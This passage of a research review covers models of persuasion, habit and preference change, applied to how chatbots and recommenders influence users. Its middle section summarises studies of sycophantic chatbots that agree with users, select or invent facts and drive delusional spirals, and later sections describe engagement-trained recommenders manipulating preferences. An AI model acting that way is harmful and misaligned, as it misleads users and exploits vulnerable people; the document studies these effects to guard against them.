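In social judgement theory, developed by Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland, each person has a range of positions they accept and a range they reject. People see a position in the accepted range as closer to their own than it is. A position in the rejected range seems more extreme than it is and persuades them less. People who care a lot about an issue reject more positions. A modeller has to decide where these ranges end and whether persuasion drops suddenly or gradually at the boundary.

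In Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when they hold conflicting thoughts. A user model based on this theory would need to track the user's level of discomfort and the commitments that a new belief would threaten. Someone who hears a good argument against their view can relieve the discomfort by changing the view or by deciding that the speaker is a fool, and the theory doesn't predict which they will do. Researchers also disagree about when dissonance arises. In Cooper and Fazio's 1984 revision, summarised in the encyclopedia entry *Attitude change*, the discomfort comes from having freely done something that may have bad consequences, not from inconsistency alone, so hearing an opposing argument need not cause any dissonance. Some classic evidence for the theory is weak because a person's choice between two options can reveal an existing preference that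 researchers then mistake for a change.

*Psychological Discrepancy in Message-Induced Belief Change* (Huang, Fink and Cai, 2021) compares several ways of turning such ideas into equations. It starts from weighted averaging and adds a discount, Δ, which falls from 1 towards 0 as a message seems more distant from the person's own view. This perceived distance depends on the actual gap divided by the range of positions the person has in mind. Dissonance theory suggests that Δ should reduce the weight of the message, because people disparage it, while social judgement theory suggests that Δ should alter the position people think the message takes.

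In the tram example, suppose Δ is 0.5. If Δ halves the argument's weight, the resident moves from 50 to 53.3. If Δ halves the argument's position, the result depends on where the scale's zero is, which none of the theories specifies. On the original scale, the argument counts as 40 instead of 80, and she moves to 48, away from the argument. If zero is set at her own opinion, the argument stands at 30 and counts as 15, and the same equation gives the equivalent of 53 on the original scale.

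Huang and colleagues tested four versions on 448 people, varying how extreme the message was and how wide a range of positions people had in mind. The version that reduces the weight received the most support. The rate of discounting is less certain. Fink and colleagues (1983) had earlier estimated it at 0.015 when people read two messages and 0.004 when they read one, and the lower figure was barely larger than its standard error of 0.003. They also found that an extreme message followed by a moderate one changed beliefs more than the reverse order, apparently because the extreme one made the moderate one seem closer. The belief-adjustment rule above predicts that order makes no difference when both messages are on the same side of a person's opinion.

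### A strong argument against a firm view

Suppose a man firmly rates a claim at 90 and hears a strong argument against it. To compare Bayes' rule with the belief-adjustment model, we assume the argument would lower a belief from 50 to 40 under either. In the averaging model, his view has a weight of 9, and the argument has a position of 20 and a weight of 1. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the assistant's share stays at 0.25 and its position at 20, but λ is lowered to 0.4.

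| Account | What happens to the belief at 90 | Observation that would favour this account |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | Falls to 86 | People who start surer fall by fewer points |
| Weighted averaging | Falls to 83 | An argument twice as far away causes twice the fall |
| Belief-adjustment | Falls to 72 | People who start surer fall by more points |
| Friedkin–Johnsen | Falls to 83, then climbs back | The belief recovers after the messages stop |
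| Elaboration likelihood | Falls if he thinks the argument through | Distraction removes the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones |
| Social judgement | Hardly moves, or even rises | He sees the argument as more extreme than neutral readers do |
| Cognitive dissonance | Falls, or his opinion of the speaker does | People who downgrade the speaker most change their belief least |

Existing studies conflict on how belief change depends on the distance between a message and a person's current belief. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which belief change grows in proportion to this distance, others in which it levels off, and others in which it rises and then falls. EBSCO's general overview, *Attitude formation and change*, supports the view that very distant messages persuade less. The reason is also disputed. One explanation is that people think of more counterarguments to a distant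 message. Kaplowitz and Fink found no link between distance and counterarguments in 1991, but did find one later, when they gave participants longer to think. That fits the elaboration likelihood model, in which an argument's content matters only if people are able to think about it.

Measuring average belief change isn't enough to show which model is right. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people consider controversial topics, either by debating a chatbot or by reading a fixed statement. People's opinions barely changed. That could mean that they gave their own views a lot of weight, stayed anchored to their initial views, found the chatbot's position unacceptable or had a low opinion of the chatbot. These explanations can predict different results in longer conversations. In the example above, averaging and Friedkin–Johnsen both put the man at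 83 after one argument. After ten different arguments of the same kind, averaging puts him at 53, while Friedkin–Johnsen puts him at 80.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

All the models above treat the message as given, but a chatbot's next message depends on what the user just wrote. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the chatbot moved further towards the participants than they moved towards it. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it tends to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

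Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a user who updates perfectly by Bayes' rule. A claim is either true or false, and the user starts at 50%. In each round:

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to her current confidence. At 70% confidence, she asserts the claim 70% of the time.
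2. The chatbot privately sees two facts, each of which points towards the truth with probability 3/5.
3. With probability π it picks whatever reply would most strengthen the opinion she stated, and may invent a fact to do so. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. She updates as though the chatbot always reported facts at random.

Each reply multiplies her odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so 12 more misleading replies than correct ones take her past 99% confidence in the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if this happens within 100 rounds, and they simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of π. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot and significantly more common when π was 0.1. When π was 1, half of the conversations spiraled. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals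 at every level, so the feedback does harm beyond that of false information.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts helps but does not solve the problem. If the user states the false view, there is a 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, chance that at least one of the two facts supports it. A chatbot that always looks for such a fact will therefore find one 64% of the time, whereas the user expects misleading facts only 40% of the time.

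Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates π during the conversation. She spirals much less often, but when π is between 0.1 and 0.5, she still spirals more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5, the flattery becomes obvious and she stops trusting the chatbot. With this user, a chatbot limited to true facts causes more spirals than one that invents facts, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

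The study is a simulation with parameters chosen for plausibility. Chandra and colleagues regard the ideal Bayesian as an upper limit on how well people could resist spiraling. This is open to question, because a person who ignored the chatbot would never spiral, and one who stayed anchored to a moderate first opinion would not become certain.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) combines a similar argument with an experiment. Suppose a Bayesian user states a hypothesis drawn from her current beliefs, the chatbot replies with an example generated as if that hypothesis were true, and she treats the example as independent evidence. Batista and Griffiths prove that her beliefs afterwards, averaged over the possible hypotheses and examples, equal her beliefs before. A population of such users therefore makes no progress towards the truth, but an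 individual who keeps stating the same hypothesis grows increasingly confident in it. A penalty on shifts in the population's average belief would be zero despite these individual shifts.

In the experiment, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was simply that all the numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Participants saw further examples from a chatbot over three rounds, and rated their confidence out of 100:

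| Chatbot's examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Standard GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The standard chatbot behaved much like the one instructed to confirm. The evidence is stronger for confidence than for discovery, because discovery did not differ statistically significantly between confirming and contradicting examples. The task is also abstract, with nothing at stake, so people may respond differently when they already have strong views or reasons to care about the answer.

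Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a different conclusion about mild sycophancy. They write the user's belief as log-odds, H, which is zero at even odds. When the user has no initial leaning either way, it changes over time as:

dH/dt = aH − r(e^H − e^−H)

The first term is the feedback. Its strength, a, is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's liking for flattery. The second term pulls the belief back to even odds, with a strength set by r. If a is less than 2r, every belief eventually returns to even odds. Above that threshold, even a slight leaning grows until the two terms balance. If r is 0.5, the threshold is 1, and a feedback strength of 2 takes the user to about 90% confidence in whichever view she leaned towards. Ghosh and colleagues show that strong outside evidence can dislodge such a belief.

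In the model by Ghosh and colleagues, feedback below the threshold causes no lasting shift, so a designer setting a penalty could treat mild agreement as harmless. But in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, sycophancy in a tenth of replies already raises the risk. The results differ because Ghosh and colleagues assume that beliefs are pulled back to even odds, which doesn't happen to a Bayesian who keeps all her evidence. They offer no human data to show that it happens to people.

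Real conversations provide some evidence about the feedback, though not about the threshold. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. In their statistical model, every such message raises the odds of further ones, from the same speaker and from the other, and the effect then fades. The researchers estimated a strength and a half-life for each path:

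| Path of influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns of the speaker affected) |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| User to the same user | 1.01 | 2.40 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. Its effect on them was weaker and lasted longer, though half of the direct effect of a chatbot message was gone in less than one user turn. Once it had built up, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average, because the chatbot tended to stay consistent with what it had already written.

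A model without the path from chatbot to user fitted the data significantly worse, so the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's later ones. But something else, such as a worsening illness, could drive both. The labels also record what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed, and the participants had suffered severe episodes and donated their logs to a study of harm. The strengths therefore can't be used as settings in a model of ordinary users. If the pattern is right, though, a designer estimating a chatbot's effect would need to model the whole conversation, including how the chatbot responds to its own earlier replies, rather than add up the separate effects of its messages.

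## Economic models of preferences that depend on past choices

A person's earlier choices also affect what they do next. Someone who smokes this year is more likely to smoke next year, and someone who listens to a lot of jazz tends to want more of it. Economists model this by giving each person a stock of past experience that changes the utility they get from each new choice. Unlike the listeners and readers in the psychological models, the people in these models choose what to consume and may foresee how it will affect them. Economists disagree about whether preferences themselves change.

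### Fixed tastes and a changing stock

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and much the same in everyone. In their account, people don't value an hour of listening for itself. They value the music appreciation, M, that they produce with it, along with everything else they enjoy, Z:

U = U(M, Z)

M_t = M(h_t, S_t)

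Here h_t is the time spent listening and S_t is "consumption capital", a stock of skill that grows with past appreciation and with education. The function U never changes. Listening builds the stock, and a larger stock makes each hour yield more appreciation. The same amount of appreciation therefore takes less time relative to other pleasures.

Suppose the bebop listener's stock doubles, so that a given amount of appreciation takes half the time. If his demand for appreciation has a price elasticity of 1.5, he now consumes 2.8 times as much of it and listens for 41% more hours. If the elasticity is 0.5, he gets 41% more appreciation from 29% fewer hours. (This ignores a complication in the full model, where people also listen today in order to build up skill for later.)

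Stigler and Becker model heroin the same way, except that using it runs down a stock of "euphoric capital", so each dose gives less euphoria. If the stock halves and the elasticity of demand for euphoria is 0.5, the user's euphoria falls by 29% while heroin use rises by 41%. A 41% increase in use can therefore come from a listener who gets more out of each hour or from an addict who gets less out of each dose. Stigler and Becker suggest telling the two apart by how strongly they respond to price, since growing use goes with elastic demand for the listener and inelastic demand for the addict.

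They also explain advertising without a change in taste. An advert changes a household's beliefs, correct or not, about what it gets from a product. If an advert convinces a buyer that a $20 perfume confers twice the prestige she thought, the price of a unit of prestige halves for her, and she may buy more perfume even though her desire for prestige hasn't changed.

Habits can also come from the cost of searching for alternatives. In another of their examples, a shopper searches for a good price, stays with that supplier for r purchases, and then searches again. The best r is approximately √(2C/(gp)), where C is the cost of a search, p is the price found and g is the rate at which the deal worsens with each purchase. With a search cost of $10, a price of $5 and a rate of 1%, the shopper should buy from the same supplier 20 times before searching again. Someone who opens the same chatbot every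 morning may likewise be staying with it until another search is worthwhile.

This makes it hard to design a penalty. If the penalty applies to changes in U, it is zero for every system, including one that gets its users addicted. If it applies to changes in how people rank everyday options, such as bebop against ballads, it penalises a good music course. The designer could apply it to the stock instead, but would have to decide which kinds of stock are harmful. More data on the listener would not settle this, because the two descriptions can fit the same behaviour.

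A commentary in Mises Daily objects that Stigler and Becker rule out changes of taste by definition, by renaming them. Stigler and Becker concede that their claim has no direct proof and ask readers to judge it by whether it produces better predictions. That standard is reasonable for economists explaining demand, but it doesn't help a designer who wants to protect users, because a model can predict demand well while counting deception as a change in price.

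### Habit and rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, develop the idea into a full model of addiction. A person's utility at each moment, u(y, c, S), depends on ordinary consumption y, on current use of the addictive good c, and on the stock S left by past use. Leaving out whatever the person spends on deliberately changing the stock, it follows

dS/dt = c − δS

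where δ is the rate at which the effects of past use wear off. In daily steps this becomes S_{t+1} = (1 − δ)S_t + c_t.

Suppose someone talks to a companion chatbot for one hour a day and the stock loses 30% of its value a day. The stock settles where the daily loss equals the daily gain, so 0.3S = 1 and S is 3.33. After a week without the chatbot, it falls to 3.33 × 0.7⁷, or about 0.27. After another week of daily use, it is back to 3.08, so measuring this person at the end of the week without the chatbot would give a very different result from measuring them a week later.

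The stock matters for behaviour only if it affects use. In the simplest habit model, people don't look ahead, and daily use is a + bS, where a is the use they would choose with no history and b is the strength of the habit. The effect of an intervention then depends heavily on b:

| Habit strength b | Share of a one-off addition to the stock left after a week | Eventual effect of a feature that at first adds 10 minutes a day |
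|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 10 minutes |
| 0.1 | 21% | 15 minutes |
| 0.2 | 48% | 30 minutes |
| 0.35 | 141% | Grows without limit |

At a habit strength of 0.2, a one-day test of the feature would show a third of its eventual effect. Above 0.3, the habit adds to the stock faster than the stock wears off, and Becker and Murphy call the balance point an unstable steady state. Suppose b is 0.35 and a is −0.1, which puts the balance point at a stock of 2. Two users who start at 1.9 and 2.1 will be at about 1.6 and 2.4 a month later, and still moving apart. If a one-day promotion lifts someone from 1.9 to 2.1, its effect therefore grows after the promotion ends, and a penalty that assumes effects fade would badly understate it.

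Becker and Murphy use this to explain how temporary stress can leave people permanently addicted. Their example is soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam. Most quit after returning to the United States but many did not, which is what one would expect if the soldiers came home on different sides of a threshold.

In their own model, b is not a fixed number, because people take the future into account. The full price of a cigarette is its price in the shop plus the money value of the harm it does to later health and earnings. Past use raises the appeal of smoking now, but it can also raise the future cost of smoking more. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted when using more today leads them to use more later, which happens if

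(σ + 2δ)·α_cS > −α_SS

The rate σ measures how heavily the person discounts the future. α_cS is the amount by which a larger stock raises the value of another unit of use, and −α_SS is the amount by which a larger stock raises the harm of adding to it. Let δ be 0.3, α_cS be 1 and α_SS be −0.8. For a patient person with σ at 0.05, the left side is 0.65, which is below 0.8, so the good is not addictive. For an impatient person with σ at 0.25, it is 0.85, so the good is addictive. The same chatbot could thus be addictive for one user and not for another, even if it affected their pleasure in the same way.

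### Do people see it coming?

Many people find the foresight in this model implausible. Becker and Murphy respond by citing an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on the dangers of smoking. Between 1964 and 1975, smoking fell by over a third among men aged 21 to 24, although the worst damage to their health was decades away. This is good evidence that smokers don't ignore the future altogether, but much weaker evidence that they plan their addictions, because someone can react to frightening news without working out how today's cigarette will change next year's cravings. Makris, an economist at the University of Leicester, adds that consumers are often not fully aware of how addictive a good is for them.

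A forward-looking smoker who expects cigarettes to become more expensive next year should cut down now, because a habit built up this year will be more expensive to maintain, whereas a short-sighted smoker should wait until the price rises. A sharper test is therefore whether current consumption is linked to future consumption, and economists have used prices to help isolate that link.

Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the standard version of this test to ordinary groceries and found that milk, eggs and oranges also appeared to be rationally addictive. This is probably because total sales of such goods change slowly. This year's milk sales resemble last year's and next year's whether or not people crave milk, and researchers using the test can mistake that resemblance for addiction. The milk result doesn't show that cigarettes are not addictive, but it means that a positive result from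 total sales data is weak evidence of addiction. Data on individuals require similar care, because lasting differences between people can look like habit. Better evidence comes from changing people's incentives at random and tracking what they do afterwards.

People may also look ahead and still get the future wrong. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) describe projection bias, a tendency to expect one's future tastes to be closer to one's present tastes than they will be. In their formula, a person in state s′ predicts the value of consuming c in a future state s as

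(1 − α)·u(c, s) + α·u(c, s′)

where α runs from 0, for accurate prediction, to 1, for someone who assumes that nothing will change. Suppose a day without the companion chatbot costs its user 3 units of discomfort per unit of stock. At the settled stock of 3.33, the cost is 10. With α at 0.5, a new user with no stock expects it to be only 5, so she underestimates how attached she will become. Once attached, she makes the opposite mistake. After a week's abstinence a day without the chatbot would cost her about 0.8, but she expects about 5.4, which may put her off trying.

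In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira reports a well-known experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which people chose a snack a week ahead and could change their choice when the snack arrived. Of those who had chosen a healthy snack, between 62% and 82% switched to an unhealthy one, depending on how hungry they were each time. Ferreira presents this as a case of people giving too much weight to immediate rewards, which explains why someone would switch at the last moment but not why hunger today would affect a choice about next week's snack. To the extent that hunger does affect that choice, projection bias is the better explanation.

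Temptation and habit are also easy to confuse in everyday behaviour, because both lead to heavy use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, separated them with a randomised experiment on about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their smartphone use. The researchers offered some participants money to spend less time on social media and similar apps for a few weeks. These participants kept using the apps less after the payments stopped, which is evidence of habit, because the earlier payments could affect later use only through some lasting change they had caused. A habit stock that lost 30% a day and did not reinforce itself would have almost disappeared within two weeks. The measured effect lasted longer, so digital habits either fade more slowly or reinforce themselves.

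To detect temptation, Allcott and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group a tool for limiting their own future screen time, without paying them to use the apps less. People who expect to use their phones exactly as much as they want to have no reason to set limits, yet those with the tool substantially reduced their use. Fitting an economic model to these results, the researchers attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems. They also found that people gave little thought to habit formation. Participants who knew they would later be paid to use the apps less hardly cut down beforehand, whereas a rational addict would have done so to make the later reduction easier.

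This is the best evidence here for stocks of habit and against the degree of foresight that Becker and Murphy assume. However, the 31% estimate depends on the fitted model and on a sample of volunteers. It also compares people's use of the apps with the use they would choose if they had no self-control problems, with the apps available in both cases. Measuring an induced shift would require comparing people who have the apps with people who don't, so a designer can't simply use 31% as the share of use that a platform causes. Chatbots may also differ from social media in how tempting they are and how quickly people form habits of using them.

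### Choosing what to value

In all these models the stock changes as a by-product of what people consume. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, suppose instead that people choose their preferences, at least in part. A person adopts a worldview, which determines how much satisfaction each experience gives, and can hold a mixture of several. In each period she acts on her present worldview and picks the one she will have next. She chooses it to maximise

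(1 − w)·U(new worldview, x) + w·U(present worldview, x)

where x is what she will do under the new worldview. The weight w on her present worldview limits the choice. Bernheim and colleagues call the underlying trait mindset flexibility. Someone with complete flexibility has a w of 0 and adopts whatever outlook will make her happiest, while someone with a w near 1 judges every prospective outlook by the values she has now.

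Suppose a woman who loves ballads gets 10 units of satisfaction from playing them and 2 from playing bebop. If she became a bebop fan, she would get 14 from bebop and 1 from ballads. Converting is worth 14(1 − w) + 2w to her, where w is the weight she puts on her current tastes, so it beats the 10 she gets now only if w is below a third. If her music service drops ballads, remaining a ballad lover gives her only 2, and converting is better at any w below 1. The fox in the fable makes a similar change when he can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Bernheim and colleagues prove more generally that when only one action is possible, people end up with the worldview that gives them the most satisfaction from it.

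The same reasoning explains conformity. If the woman's friends mock her ballads so much that playing them is worth only 1 to her, she will play bebop instead. Once she is going to play it anyway, she gains by learning to love it, so her tastes change as well as her playlist. Stigler and Becker explain why people follow fashion without any change in tastes. In their model, everyone wants social distinction, and people buy new clothes to restore the standing they lose when others buy new clothes. Becker's *Accounting for Tastes* (1996) later added a stock of social capital to the stock formed by personal experience. Depending on the model, two people ending up with identical playlists can count as a preference shift or as none, as with the listener's growing skill.

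Preferences can also change well before behaviour does. Suppose a man spends his evenings with friends. Under his present outlook, an evening with friends has a value of 4 and an evening with a chatbot has a value of 0. Under a more easily contented outlook, the values would be 7 and 8. If w is 0.5 and he discounts each future period by 10%, the formulas of Bernheim and colleagues predict that he will move towards the new outlook in steps, with the weight on his old outlook falling from 1 to 0.73, 0.52, 0.20 and finally 0. He keeps seeing his friends until the last step, when he switches to the chatbot. He changes gradually because, judged by his old outlook, becoming more contented while he still sees his friends is less bad than spending an evening with the chatbot. An interaction log would show no chatbot use during the first three changes, so a penalty based on it would miss the gradual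 change in his preferences and register only a sudden shift at the end.

Bernheim and colleagues also consider naive people, who don't foresee such a path because they believe that each new worldview will be permanent. These people never return to a worldview they have left, because each one they switch to is more satisfying on its own terms than the last. If the number of possible worldviews is finite, they eventually stop switching. *The Dynamics of Chosen Beliefs* applies a similar idea to beliefs, where people trade off the comfort of an optimistic belief against the bad decisions it leads to. It argues that the evidence on wishful thinking makes sense only if people partly overlook how they have distorted their own beliefs in the past.

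The chosen-preferences theory explains many familiar patterns with few assumptions, which is also a reason for caution. Bernheim and colleagues offer it as a source of potential explanations, and w is hard to measure because people choose their worldviews in private. Mere exposure would also predict that the woman comes to like bebop after the ballads disappear. The two accounts make different predictions for the period when she knows that the ballads are about to disappear but has not yet heard any more bebop, because only someone who chooses her tastes would have a reason to start changing them then. Carroll and colleagues used the theory to generate the true preferences of their simulated users, which shows that it is precise enough to compute with but does not test it on people.

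### When the standard of judgement changes

Becker and Murphy reply to critics who say that real addicts are miserable. In their model, people often become addicted because something such as a divorce or a death has made them unhappy, and they would be even unhappier if someone took the addictive good away. This last claim follows if people have stable preferences and foresee the consequences, but not if they are subject to projection bias or temptation, because they may then have started by mistake or may want help to stop.

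Correcting people's mistakes would not be enough if their values have changed too. Ferreira argues that attempts to read welfare from selected choices fail when preferences change, or when people become habituated or addicted. In the example of the man and his friends, each chatbot evening is a loss of 4 by his old outlook, because he could have had an evening worth 4 and got one worth 0. By his new outlook, it is a gain of 1. Weighting the two outlooks equally gives a loss of 1.5, but putting 90% of the weight on the new one gives a gain of 0.5. Neither his choices nor a perfect model of how he changes can determine the weights.

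Regret is not a reliable guide either, because *Aspiration Traps* describes how people's choices can reshape their later attitudes so that they stay in a poor situation without regretting it. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* suggests asking people about their second-order preferences, which are the preferences they would like to have. A smoker may wish he didn't crave cigarettes, and a beginner at jazz may hope to learn to love it, so the answers could separate some habits that people would welcome from others that they would not. But a system that changes what people want may also change what they want to want, so a designer would do better to ask both before people start using the system and afterwards. If the answers differ, the designer again has to decide which to respect.

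## Models of preference change learned from interaction logs

In every model so far, a researcher had to write the rule by which people change, and few of those rules have been checked against real users. A network might instead learn how people change from interaction logs, which are platforms' records of what they showed millions of people and what those people picked. Carroll and colleagues tried this in their 2022 work on recommenders, which still seems to be the most complete attempt to derive a penalty on induced shifts from logs.

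Engineers had trained simulated users on logs before, mainly because testing a recommender on real customers is slow and expensive. Chen, Li and colleagues trained a model to imitate users' behaviour and learn what they find rewarding (*Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System*, 2018). They then trained a recommender on the simulated users and reported a higher click rate. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation* (2019) fits a model of clicks to logged data and uses it to generate new click sequences for training. Shi and colleagues built Virtual-Taobao, a similar simulator for online shopping, in 2019.

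Researchers built these simulators to train better recommenders, and nobody used them to measure how a recommender affects its users. Penalizing preference shifts requires a quantity that represents the user's preferences. A click simulator can correctly predict that a listener will pick more bebop next month without containing any such quantity for her taste.

### From logged choices to forecast preferences

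For each user, the log contains a series of slates, which are the lists of items on offer at each step, and the item the user picked from each slate. Carroll and colleagues train a network to take this history and output a probability distribution over the user's preferences at the next step. The log contains no preferences to compare this with, so they pass the distribution through an assumed choice model to get a prediction about something the log does contain:

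P(next choice) = Σ_u P(next choice | preferences u, next slate) · P(u | history)

Training adjusts the network until the choices that users really made come out as likely as possible.

Suppose the network gives a listener a 70% chance of being a bebop fan and a 30% chance of being a ballad fan, and the next slate has one track of each kind. If fans in the choice model pick their favourite kind 88% of the time, the predicted chance that she picks bebop is 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12, or about 65%. The prediction would be the same if the network were certain that she had a single, mild taste for bebop. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that several distributions over preferences can fit the same choices. In their simulations, restricting the network to distributions with a few smooth peaks was enough to recover good estimates.

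To forecast preferences under a policy that nobody has deployed, they use the trained network as a simulator:

1. Give the network the user's real history and get a distribution over the next preferences.
2. Draw the slate that the new policy would show.
3. Use the choice model to draw a simulated choice from that slate.
4. Add the slate and the choice to the history, and repeat up to the chosen horizon.
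5. Run the whole simulation many times and average the distributions at each step.

The averaging matters because a distribution can move either when the listener's taste changes or when her picks give new evidence about it. Even if her taste is fixed, the chance that she is a bebop fan rises from 70% to about 95% if she picks bebop in one run, and falls to 24% if she picks the ballad in another. Weighted by how often each pick happens, the two chances average 70%. A good model's average therefore moves away from 70% only if the model predicts that her taste will change.

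This procedure starts from users' current preferences, so if an old recommender has already pushed them to an extreme, the forecast treats that extreme as their starting point. To deal with this, Carroll and colleagues train a second network to infer a user's initial preferences from her later choices, and a third to predict how those preferences would have developed under a different policy. The log contains no examples of what the same users would have done under another policy, so the third network learns by reconstructing what they actually did from their estimated initial preferences.

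All these forecasts require the network to handle histories unlike those in its training data. Carroll and colleagues hope that logs collected under many policies will make this possible.

### Two reference courses and a distance between them

The penalty compares the user's predicted preferences under a policy with two baselines that the designers consider safe. Carroll and colleagues call the first baseline, the user's initial preferences, very crude.

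For the second, they imagine how preferences would develop in a user who could see all available content and take it in. No such users exist, so they substitute a recommender that picks content at random, and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". Neither course of development covers every harmless change, so the penalty will sometimes punish a policy for a good one. They accept this for the sake of caution.

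The distance between a policy's course and a safe one is the value of the picked items to the user as she has become, minus their value to the user she would have been:

D = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe]

where x_t is the item the user picks under the policy, u_t is her preference at that step and u_t^safe is her preference on the safe course.

This distance is unusual because it depends on which items the policy serves. Suppose tastes and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between it and the user's taste. A policy moves a user's taste from 0° to 80°. If she then picks an item at 80°, the distance for that step is 0.83. If she picks one at 40°, she likes it exactly as much as she would have before the shift, so the distance is zero. If she picks one at 0°, the distance is −0.83, and the policy gets a bonus. The distance therefore measures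 how much a policy gains from a shift. This suits the worry that recommenders will make users easier to please, but it misses policies that change people without gaining from it.

With the equal weights used in the experiments, a policy's score is the sum of three values for each picked item: to the user as she is, to her initial self and to her self under the random recommender. (The paper's pseudocode adds the distances instead of subtracting them. That would reward shifts, and the reported results fit subtraction.)

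### A random feed as a stand-in for no feed

Carroll and colleagues describe the random recommender as an approximation to having no recommender, but a large experiment on real people makes this hard to accept. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian video platform similar to TikTok to replace the personalised feeds of 2 million users with randomly chosen posts, while 6 million users kept the usual algorithm. She focused on "toxic" posts, meaning abusive political posts aimed mainly at India's Muslim minority.

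On average, people with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts over a month. But those who had rarely seen such posts before now saw more of them, about 13 instead of 10, because the algorithm had been filtering them out. For these users, whether the personalised feed increases or decreases hostility can depend on the baseline. Suppose each toxic post makes a user slightly more hostile. The personalised feed then makes her less hostile than the random feed would, because she sees about three fewer toxic posts. But it makes her more hostile than she would be without the app, unless she would have found as many toxic posts elsewhere.

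Real users also spent 35% less time on the platform, and the most affected users reported spending more time on other apps. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users can't leave, because they must pick something from every slate. The paper notes that adding an option to choose nothing would fix this, but a designer would still have to model what people do when they leave.

In Kalra's survey, the personalised feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes relative to a random feed, despite its large effects on behaviour. The estimates were precise enough to rule out changes of 5 percentage points. We can't tell from the survey how either group would compare with people who had no feed.

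According to *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, people learn more about what they like from varied experience than from repetitive experience. So a random feed may also reveal tastes that people would never have discovered on their own, and the method would count these discoveries as natural.

Replacing the baseline with another standard may not be enough. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences change, and find that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

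### The experiment

Real users' preferences are hidden, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they could look up. The simulation represents tastes and content as directions on a circle, divided into 36 steps of 10°. The users' tastes start at around 130° and change according to a version of the chosen-preferences theory, in which people drift towards tastes that the feed they expect will satisfy.

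The researchers designed the setup so that the recommender has an incentive to manipulate users. Users with tastes near 270° choose much more consistently than those near 80° (β is 4 instead of 1 in the choice model). Offered an even mix of content, a user at 270° would get an average value of about 0.86 from each pick, compared with 0.45 at 80°. A recommender scored on engagement therefore gains by moving users to 270°, although under a random recommender they mostly drift towards 80°.

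The log for training the networks consisted of 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, of which the researchers kept a quarter for checking predictions. They then trained recommenders that were either myopic, counting only the next step, or long-horizon, and trained each kind with and without the penalty. In the first comparison, the recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves and the researchers scored them using the true rule of change:

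| Recommender | Value to users as they became | Value to their initial selves | Value to their selves under a random feed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, by serving content that had negative value under its users' original preferences. The myopic recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty raised the long-horizon recommender's combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 and reduced its engagement by about 30%, which the paper describes as a slight loss.

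The penalised recommenders trained on the combined score, so their high score shows only that the optimisation worked and that the goal was compatible with decent engagement. It is evidence that users are better off only if the score is a good measure of their interests, which the experiment assumes.

The table also shows how oddly the distance measure behaves. For the penalised long-horizon recommender, the distance from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21, or −0.93. Its users liked what they picked less than they would have at the start, and the objective rewarded the recommender for this.

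### What the learned model got wrong

A real designer wouldn't know the true rule of change. Carroll and colleagues therefore scored the long-horizon recommenders again using the learned model, and also trained new ones entirely inside it. The last two columns below follow from their figures by subtraction:

| Recommender | Trained on | True score | Estimated score | True distance from random feed | Estimated distance |
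|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Simulated users | 6.33 | 8.91 | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| Penalised | Simulated users | 16.05 | 14.87 | 0.71 | 1.54 |
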